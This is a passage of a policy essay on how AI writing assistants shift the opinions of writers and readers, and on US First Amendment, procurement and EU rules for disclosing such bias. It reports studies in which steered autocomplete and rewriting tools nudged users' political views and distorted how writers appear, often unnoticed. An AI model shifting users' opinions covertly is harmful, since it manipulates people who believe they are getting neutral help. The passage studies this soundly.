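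Warnings about bias sometimes work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. People in such a conversation can tell that the chatbot is arguing with them. Someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence may not think of it as an argument, which may be why the warnings about autocomplete had so little effect.

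### How suggestions change the writing process

Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to explain why opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they had written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also have been easier to recall when participants took the survey.

Bhat and colleagues replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Many had stopped looking for their own ideas and were deciding whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two said they had read the first few suggestions in full but later pressed tab before they had finished reading.

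Suggestions sometimes influenced writers who rejected them. One participant who disliked the tool's praise of social media wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined the subject. Three of the 19 found the suggestions mainly intrusive, including a trained writer who complained that they "almost never" went in the right direction.

The logs of 1,291 sessions are consistent with these accounts. On average, people with the tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without it. They apparently spent much of the saved typing time judging suggestions. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high counting only the words the writer typed.

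Those odds probably overstate the tool's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. Someone who began with online bullying would probably have seen more suggestions about it. It is better to compare the groups that had a positive assistant, a critical assistant or none. These groups wrote about different topics, and the differences matched the suggestions. Writers who used an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics.

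Writers could reject any suggestion, but they could not control which ideas the tool offered. This weakens the comparison with a spelling checker, whose suggestions concern a word the writer has already chosen.

### How far this applies to ordinary tools

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. The results are therefore good evidence that a one-sided completion tool can change what people think. They don't show that Gmail or Word does so, or how one-sided those products are.

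An ordinary tool probably has a weaker effect. Its suggestions may slightly favour legal abortion, as many of the edits tested by Tsirtsis and colleagues did, but it won't repeatedly argue for one side. On many subjects it may not consistently favour any side. Bhat and colleagues expect the interruptions to occur with more neutral tools too, but caution that the persuasive effects may depend on an opinionated assistant.

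The kind of tool probably matters too. Autocomplete makes suggestions while a person may still be deciding what to say, but a tenant who pastes in a finished complaint about the landlord has already decided. The autocomplete experiments don't show that polishing a finished text changes its author's mind.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, notes that paid participants have less reason than real users to check that a suggestion matches what they mean. Experiments with longer suggestions may therefore overestimate their influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within days, or it may build up in people who use such a tool every day.

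Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That may be true of a close election, but the experiments measured survey answers, and no one has shown that autocomplete changed a vote. A more useful experiment would record people's opinions, give them an unmodified commercial tool and ask about those opinions again a month later.

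Deliberate steering can also have results that many people would welcome. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people used AI suggestions to evaluate a man, John, and a woman, Jennifer. When the suggestions for Jennifer were neutral or stressed her warmth, people offered her significantly less pay than John. When they stressed her analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The suggestions changed the words people used, without trying to persuade them or make them aware of any bias. An employer might well want such a feature, and a maker should arguably be free to offer it. But the feature can affect people who never used the tool, and one designed with the opposite aim could be just as hard to notice.

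### How readers see the writer

Röttger and colleagues studied ordinary assistance, with no instruction to favour a side. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100, rating how strongly they agreed, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph giving their opinion on each. An AI model then wrote its own version of the paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version, but they usually left it unchanged and preferred it to their own.

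A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. About ten readers rated each paragraph and its writer on 29 attributes, such as clarity, confidence and likely income. The researchers measured distortion, a systematic difference in how readers perceived the same writer with and without AI. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would publish a version they liked less.

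With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions (+4.5 points out of 100), more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7). Readers also thought them better educated and richer, and the odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high.

A writer can therefore seem both calmer and more extreme. But in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment, people who relied heavily on AI were more likely to write neutral essays. The two results may be compatible, because Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to express, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could leave the argument to the model. A tool may express a user's clear view emphatically but produce vague text when the user has none.

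The tool changed readers' impressions most when the writer gave it little to work from. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. An office worker who asks for a whole email from a one-line instruction is probably giving up more control over how they come across than someone who pastes in a draft.

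The AI versions also made writers seem more alike in confidence. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. This may help a shy writer whom readers would otherwise ignore. But doubt is sometimes part of an opinion, and a reader of the AI version is less likely to notice it.

Röttger and colleagues asked writers and readers some of the same questions, and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate. This counts against the possible defence that the AI simply expressed the writers' real views more clearly, because readers' impressions should then have moved closer to what the writers reported about themselves.

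The study covered only political opinions in Britain and used models from 2025. People may edit more carefully when an employer or a neighbour will read the result.

### Whether readers act differently

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the more confident tone affected readers by having 802 new readers play a game with real money. In each round, a reader had 20p and could pass any of it to the person who wrote a paragraph. The researchers told readers that this amount would triple and that the writer could then send some back, so passing on more money was a sign of trust. On average, readers passed on 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

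In another study, 7,996 readers gave their opinions on propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. That is a small difference for one paragraph, though it could add up if people read many such paragraphs.

Both studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs, half with the largest distortions in the main study and half with the smallest. When the distortion was large, AI assistance increased trust in writers by 2.49p and persuasion by 2.87 points. When it was small, trust rose by only 0.58p and persuasion did not rise significantly.

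This pattern suggests that distortion makes AI-assisted writing more persuasive, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers chose existing pairs rather than varying the distortion at random. They had also found that distortion was greatest where the writer's own paragraph came across as weakest, so the high-distortion group probably contained many poor human paragraphs that any competent editor could have made more convincing.

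Readers may respond well to AI-written opinions even if they distrust AI. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a British study based on the BBC programme *Question Time*, participants rated AI imitations of debate answers above the real ones. Yet most believed AI could not make a valuable contribution to public debate, and over 90% kept their opinions about AI in debates after learning which answers it had written. The people imitated had not approved these texts, so the study is more about readers' tastes than writing assistance.

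### How a small bias could spread through a population

If a tool nudges many posts in the same direction, readers may change their minds a little and then write posts that the tool nudges again. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this loop mathematically by adapting the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence, which researchers have tested against the behaviour of real groups.

Each person starts with an opinion on the 0-to-1 stance scale. In every round, the person's new opinion is a weighted average:

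new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

The symbol λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness. A person with λ = 1 would never change their mind, and one with λ = 0 would adopt an average of what they read that gives more weight to people who have more influence on them.

The tool then changes the opinion that each post expresses. If the writer's opinion is x, readers see:

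expressed opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the writer's opinion that the tool preserves, and ν (nu) is the opinion towards which it pulls every text. If m = 1, the tool changes nothing. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes opinion.

The tool's one-off bias is its average effect on people's starting opinions, before anyone has influenced anyone else:

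one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion)

Without the tool, the average opinion in this version of the model would end up where it began. With the tool, it shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by a scaling factor:

scaling factor = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose that λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8. The factor is:

0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.59

In the invented parking charge example, the average resident starts at 0.40 and the tool pulls texts towards 0.65. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. After one round, the average opinion is only 0.435, because people still give some weight to their starting opinions. In the next round they write from 0.435, and the tool pulls their texts towards 0.65 again. The average settles at about 0.48, a total shift of 0.08.

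The loop amplifies a bias only when the factor exceeds 1. This happens when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so people have to be fairly open to influence. With λ = 0.5 and the same tool, the factor is about 0.83, and the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias.

The formula also depends on the strong assumptions that everyone is equally stubborn, that nobody's opinion counts for more overall, and that every post goes through the same tool.

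Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts. They let stubbornness vary, had only some users adopt the tool, and estimated the tool's effect from edits made by Gemma 3 12B. On abortion, when 60% of users adopted the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias.

The ratio of 8.9 is the highest from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a shift in a real population. Only the network and the edits were real; the researchers generated the users' opinions and stubbornness. A high ratio also may not mean a large change in opinion, since a tiny one-off bias multiplied by 8.9 may still be small.

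The simulations leave out several factors that could weaken the effect. Real people also hear about politics from news reports and from friends in person. They may use tools with different biases, and may take a polished post less seriously if they suspect AI wrote it. On the other hand, the model also omits Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted posts are more persuasive than others. This added persuasion would strengthen the loop if one side used the tool more, but could largely cancel out if both sides used it equally.

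The model shows that a bias too small to bother any one writer could matter if a single tool edited a large share of a network's posts. It is useful for governance because it identifies what to measure, namely how far the tool shifts texts on each topic and how many people use it. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the actual effect on public opinion would require a large study on a working platform.

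### Whether writers' consent is enough

The strongest defence of these tools is that writers approve the text. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had already written their own paragraph, so convenience probably doesn't explain why they usually preferred the AI version. If an adult reads a paragraph and decides that it expresses their opinion, a regulator needs a good reason to disagree.

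However, the same writers objected to some of the changes when the researchers asked about them separately. They rated how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint:

| How the AI version made writers seem | Average change in readers' ratings | Writers' average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
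| More extreme in their politics | +4.5 | 35.0 |

A defender of the tools could reply that people often accept a drawback to get something they want, as when someone buys a car despite disliking its fuel consumption. Writers may have accepted sounding a little more extreme in exchange for being much clearer. There is evidence for this: warning them about the distortions changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. People's choices may also be a better guide to their wishes than their answers to a general question. A writer might object to "seeming more extreme" in the abstract but think a particular forceful paragraph is exactly right.

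This reply works well for changes that a writer can judge from the page, such as clarity or length, but less well for the impression a paragraph leaves on strangers. Writers in the study never saw the readers' ratings. The warnings told them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they still had to guess whether it had done so to theirs. They could therefore approve every word without knowing how readers would take it.

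A writer's consent is also weaker evidence when the tool may have changed the opinion on which that consent is based. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees started out neutral about social media, moved away from that position while writing with the tool, and "was fine with it". There is nothing wrong with being persuaded, but readers of a newspaper column know that someone is making a case. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants thought they were getting balanced help, so their satisfaction with the result is little evidence of whether they would have agreed to the influence.

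A writer can't consent on behalf of readers. If AI assistance makes an unsure person sound certain, readers may trust that person more. Speechwriters have long done this for politicians, and few people think the law should stop them. But a speechwriter works for one client, while a popular writing tool may make the same change for millions of people on both sides of an argument, and readers usually can't tell.

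For most uses, the writer's approval of the text should be enough. An applicant who wants to sound more confident in a cover letter has made a reasonable choice, even if every other applicant's letter now sounds the same. The case for outside scrutiny is stronger when a tool regularly shifts political opinions in ways its users say they don't want and can't easily detect. Even then, the evidence more clearly supports measuring the shift and telling people about it than overriding their choice of text.

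## Checking what United States law allows government to require

A law that required companies to measure how their writing tools shift political opinions, and to publish the results, would order those companies to speak. The First Amendment limits orders to speak as well as bans on speaking. How strict the limit is depends on whose speech a tool's output is, if it is anyone's, and on what the company would have to disclose.

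### Whose speech a draft is

The tenant who posts about a landlord has the simplest First Amendment claim. A law that stopped writing tools from drafting insults about landlords would make it harder for people to express themselves, as a ban on typewriters would. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so it gives the tenant no claim against a company whose tool removes the word "crook". The neighbours also have an interest, though a weaker one, because US courts recognise a right to receive speech.

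The company's claim is the disputed one. The argument for it is that people at the company decide how to train the model and what rules to give it, and the model then produces language that conveys ideas. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues that courts have long applied the First Amendment to new media and should do the same here. The argument against the claim is that speech normally has a speaker who means something by it, and nobody at the company had the tenant's sentence in mind.

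Both arguments came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot rather than a writing tool. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that his conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused his death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to the National Constitution Center, the mother replied that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. She relied partly on an old case about a talking cat named Blackie.

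In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. The ruling was narrower than the headline of The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), which said that the judge had rejected arguments that chatbots have free speech rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt".

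No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the ruling's First Amendment analysis as cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The family then settled, and Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported in January that the judge had dismissed the suit. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output is as open a question as it was before. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, thinks it does and regards the question as perhaps the ultimate issue in the remaining lawsuits, because protection would defeat most negligence claims.

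Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reads current doctrine the same way but regrets it. Mei thinks courts would protect AI-generated content despite its harms and would probably strike down many laws on moderation and disclosure. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of whoever edits it.

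A writing tool has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the chatbot in *Garcia*. That chatbot spoke to the boy as a character, and no human wrote its lines. When the tenant asks for a post about the landlord, a human intends to communicate, even if the company doesn't. A court that refused to call the output the company's speech would still have to consider whether it was the tenant's. Lawmakers would therefore be wise to assume that the First Amendment applies in some form.

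### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

The leading case on private control over other people's posts is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). It concerned laws passed by Florida and Texas in 2021 that limited how large platforms could filter, rank and label users' posts. According to the Court, both laws also required a platform to give a user reasons if it removed or altered the user's post.

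The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan also explained how the First Amendment applies to moderation, in a majority opinion that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) counts as 6–3. A platform that selects and arranges posts under its own standards is making editorial choices, as a newspaper does. In a line quoted by Kosseff, Kagan wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms insofar as they create "expressive products". The states had wanted to correct what they saw as private censorship and promote a diversity of ideas, but the majority did not accept that a state could override a company's editorial choices to produce a better balance of views.

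Huddleston (2026) points out that Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch viewed this part of the opinion as commentary that doesn't bind lower courts. The majority also limited it in a footnote, saying that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent content standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about automated decisions. In one of her examples, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects that choice even if the software does most of the deleting. Barrett was less sure about a platform that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, because the software, rather than a person, may then decide what counts as hateful.

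Lower courts have begun to rely on these doubts. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication, reports that judges cited the footnote when they declined to dismiss the District of Columbia's suit against Meta and New York's suit against TikTok. EPIC, a privacy group that reads *Moody* narrowly, thinks moderation may receive less protection when humans are less involved in it.

### Whether editing a draft is like curating a feed

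Refusals most closely resemble content moderation. People at OpenAI chose the rule that keeps "No white people" out of a roommate advertisement, and the model applies it, so the rule fits Barrett's example of protected editorial judgment.

Rewording a private draft is harder to classify. A platform offers its feed to the public as its own product, but an edited draft goes back to one person, who publishes it under their own name. Readers of the tenant's post won't think OpenAI has an opinion of the landlord. But a rewriting tool composes new sentences, which is more obviously expression than arranging other people's, as a platform mostly does. If a state ordered human ghostwriters to stop toning down their clients' complaints, a court would probably see a First Amendment problem.

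Intention may matter more than either difference. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts against atheism, and there is no sign that anyone at Google intended this, so the shift is hard to call an editorial judgment. A rewrite button that makes a post "professional" is closer to Barrett's second example, since a person picked a vague standard and left the model to apply it. In court, a company that calls its writing tool's bias accidental weakens its claim that the bias is protected expression, but if it defends the bias as its own editorial choice, customers may object.

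The footnote in *Moody* may also have the odd result that the companies that steer writers most deliberately are the hardest to regulate. The Court left undecided whether feeds that just give people what they want are protected, and a tool that changed only what its user asked it to change would resemble such a feed. A tool with strong norms of its own would have a better claim to protection.

### When government can compel disclosure

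Disclosure laws require a company to say something, though they don't dictate which posts it removes or which words it writes. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" when government compels a particular message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass this test.

Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, and businesses get even less protection against having to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no fee if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells,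 as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Calorie counts on menus are a familiar example.

California tested how far *Zauderer* reaches with a 2022 law, AB 587. Twice a year, social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue had to send the state attorney general their terms of service and a description of how they enforced them. They also had to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation, extremism and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

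X sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and upheld the reporting requirement, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. On appeal, Smith (2024) disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state called the law a transparency measure, to which Smith replied, "transparency into what?" The panel reasoned that the reports by category were not advertisements and that companies had no economic motive to write them. It said a company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but its opinion about what counts as racism or misinformation is not.

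That reasoning applied to the numbers as well as the definitions. To report how many hateful posts it had removed, a company would first have to decide which posts were hateful, using the state's categories. The panel applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could survive it.

The ruling had limits that matter for writing tools. The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them without reference to particular categories. It distinguished the Texas and Florida laws, which required moderation standards or high-level statistics without singling out controversial topics. It also suggested milder alternatives, such as making a company say whether it moderated a category without defining it, or disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why, though Smith added that the panel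 was not saying those alternatives would be constitutional.

Other courts may draw the line elsewhere. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Supreme Court increasingly seems inclined to treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would bring more disclosure laws under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit's decision is still the best guide for a writing-tool law, because it concerned reports about speech rules and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California.

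### Four duties, ranked by legal risk

No court has applied these cases to a reporting law for writing tools, so the rankings below are inferences from cases about social media.

| Duty on the company | Main legal problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish its existing speech rules | The state may also ask for definitions or reasons | Low |
| Report refusal counts | Counts by topic need contested categories | Moderate for a single total, high by topic |
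| Report political bias | The state has to define bias | High |
| Change a speech norm | The state may be rewriting protected expression | Very high |

A duty to publish existing rules resembles the parts of AB 587 that the Ninth Circuit left undecided. The legally safest version would cover only text the company already uses, such as a usage policy. Requiring a company to publish its behaviour specification is riskier, because that document mixes rules with the developer's reasons for them, and the court in *X Corp.* treated a company's reasons as different in kind from its terms. Requiring companies to write new rules on racism or election fraud would repeat the mistake California made in AB 587.

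A bill before Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), would require developers of large language models to disclose their training methods, purposes, risks, evaluation protocols and monitoring. Members of both parties introduced it in March 2026. It would not tell developers what views a model may express, so most of it is legally safer than a bill that did.

Refusal counts look like plain facts, and a single total is close to the high-level statistics in the Texas law. But a total would provide little information about speech norms, because it would hide differences between jurisdictions like the one the Oversight Board found. A breakdown by country may be less contentious than one by "hate speech" or "misinformation", because a company can tell that a request concerns Thailand without taking a position. Counting refusals still requires deciding whether an evasive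 answer is a refusal, but a law could let the company choose the definition and require it to publish that definition with the count.

A requirement to report political bias is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Suppose a state required each company to publish a number for its tool's directional bias on abortion. That number would depend on which posts went into the test and what score counted as neutral, and people who disagree about abortion would disagree about both, even if the law's defenders called the number as factual as a calorie count. In *X Corp.*, Smith gave the example of a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want this information in case the platform was politically skewed, but their interest would not make the disclosure commercial speech. AEI describes another cautionary case from 2024, *NetChoice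 v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement to write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful content.

Government can get such a number more safely by testing the tool itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured directional bias without any company's help, and a public agency could pay researchers to do the same for popular products. Publishing the results would be the government's own speech and would not force any company to say anything. But an agency run by one party could choose topics that embarrass companies it dislikes.

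An order to change a norm carries the most legal risk. If a state told companies to stop their tools from softening conservative posts, it would be pursuing the kind of balance that the majority in *Moody* said it could not impose. The order might survive if a court found that the output was nobody's speech, or that the norm was a malfunction rather than a choice, but a legislature could not count on this because *Garcia* left the question open.

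Consumer law offers a narrower route. If a company promises that its grammar checker corrects only grammar, but the product regularly changes people's arguments, the state can act against the false promise. The company could then fix the product or correct its advertising, and the state would not have to decide which arguments the tool should favour.

*Moody* is also relevant to rules that would require a tool to explain each change to the user. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether the Texas and Florida explanation rules would unduly burden expression. Requiring a written reason for every changed comma would heavily burden a tool that edits millions of texts a day, while marking the changed words automatically would take little effort.

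### Pressure without a law

Officials can influence speech norms without a statute. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had responded to a request to rank the five most recent presidents by their records on antisemitism. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last. It also called Microsoft's Copilot misleading, but didn't list it among the chatbots that put Trump last.

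Bailey relied on a Missouri law against deceptive business practices, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral. In the letters, he demanded that the companies explain whether they trained their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over "all internal records" on how they selected, curated or censored inputs. He also said they might lose the federal legal protection for services that host other people's content.

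A state can investigate a company that lies about its product, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and it is hard to see how one unwelcome ranking proves consumer fraud. Bailey's letters put official pressure on AI models. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts them with subpoenas that Representative Jim Jordan, who objected to such pressure, had sent to 16 technology companies, asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

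The law on informal government pressure on private companies goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers notices about "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional even though the commission could not ban a book itself. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. The National Rifle Association had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

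Officials may lawfully try to persuade a company that its chatbot's answers are biased, and the company may agree. Bailey's letters went further, because they came from an official who could sue, named the speech that had displeased him and referred to possible violations of the law. A court might well have seen coercion, although Bailey could have answered that asking for records is a normal first step in an investigation. No court seems to have ruled on the question. Catherine Hanaway has since replaced Bailey, the announcement has been archived with other old press releases, and Missouri doesn't appear to have taken any further public step.

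Even unlawful pressure can be hard to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court found that they had no standing, or right to bring the case, because they hadn't shown that officials had caused the restrictions they complained of or were likely to cause more. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before the government contacted them.

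That problem would be worse for someone who uses a writing tool. If the tool slightly softens a writer's criticism of the president, the writer may not notice, and couldn't tell whether the cause was an attorney general's letter, a change in training or the model's usual behavior. The company would know more, but it has to keep dealing with the official and may prefer to adjust the model quietly. Compelled disclosure can make this kind of pressure easier to apply, because the records that show the public a company's speech norms also show officials which norms to complain about.

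### The government as a customer

Federal agencies have more freedom when they buy a tool than when they regulate one. An agency that wants its letters in plain, nonpartisan language can choose software that writes that way, just as it can give its staff a style guide.

President Trump used this power in an order of July 23, 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires models bought by agencies to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

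Like one point in the test for governance, that exception treats a norm the user can see as less of a problem than a hidden one. But the order covers only what developers do on purpose, so it could miss the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, which may come largely from training data. The order is also lopsided, because the dogma it names as an example comes from one side of American politics. A company unsure what else counts as ideological has a reason to be especially careful about anything the current administration dislikes.

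The White House budget office turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo repeats the order's rule against "ideological dogmas" but leaves out its reference to DEI. At a minimum, agencies must ask a seller for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report violations.

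An agency that wants more can ask about almost every layer that shapes a writing tool's norms:

- training steps that affect how factual the answers are
- system prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block
- results and methods of the seller's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts
- changes made to comply with another country's rules
- prompts, filters or retraining added by a company that resells someone else's model

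Vought's memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes it as fairly limited, since it requires information and doesn't ban any particular model. That is true of the disclosures, but the contract terms should let agencies end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation, and the memo doesn't define which outputs are ideological. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

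Agencies have since been writing these instructions into their own rules, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in May. The most important version for writing tools is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect on October 19, 2026 and covers any "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" that handles government data and in which the model is a material feature. An office assistant that redrafts an agency's letters would normally be covered.

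In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to GSA's draft AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments from the final version (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The seller must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes the outputs materially more biased.

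The softer wording leaves GSA a lot of discretion. The agency can run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses, and it can suspend use of a model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, so a formal rulemaking with public comment still has to follow. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, with contract templates that its branches can adapt. Harper reports that the official in charge called compliance with the White House principles mandatory.

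These terms are probably lawful as long as they apply only to what agencies buy. The Supreme Court has let government set conditions on the work it pays for, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) it rejected a funding condition that controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. A contract that required a company to change the model it sells to everyone would conflict with that ruling.

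A company might make the change for everyone anyway, because one model is simpler to maintain than two. Or it could change the slant only for federal customers by giving them their own system prompt. The tenant would have no way to find out which the company had done. The disclosures that could show this go to the agency that buys the tool, and the budget office's memo doesn't require the agency to publish them.

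## Checking what European Union law and human rights standards require

The European Union already requires the largest online services to explain their speech rules and assess the harm their systems may do, requirements an American legislature would struggle to impose. But the EU wrote these rules for companies that carry other people's words, not for tools that generate text. International human rights standards protect expression of every kind, though they are binding only on governments and serve as guidance for companies.

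### Which services the Digital Services Act binds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information that their users provide. Hosting services store this information, and online platforms, such as social networks, are hosting services that also spread it to the public. Search engines are intermediaries too, but the law doesn't specify which kind. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries.

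When a platform or search engine reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate it as "very large". Most of the duties that could bring speech norms to light apply only to these services:

| Duty | Services it binds | What it could mean for a private draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services | The company must publish its limits on what users submit |
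| Reasons for restrictions (Article 17) | Hosting services | Probably nothing, unless the company deletes a stored text or suspends an account |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Very large platforms and search engines | Disputed |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | An auditor checks whichever duties apply to drafting |
| Researcher access (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Researchers could request internal data if drafting raises a systemic risk |

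Under Article 14, a company must set out in plain language any limits it places on information that users provide, including how it uses algorithms to enforce them. It must also consider users' fundamental rights when it applies those limits. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that this could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into the relationship between a platform and its users. A ban on requests for campaign material would arguably be such a limit. A tendency to make complaints milder is harder to classify as one, because it affects text the tool produces rather than information the user provides.

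Article 17 requires a company to give a user a clear and specific reason when it removes or hides the user's content, or suspends the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. If a social network takes down the tenant's post about the landlord, it should tell the tenant why. If a writing tool refuses to draft the post, there is no content to take down. If it softens a draft, the tenant's own version is still visible in the chat window.

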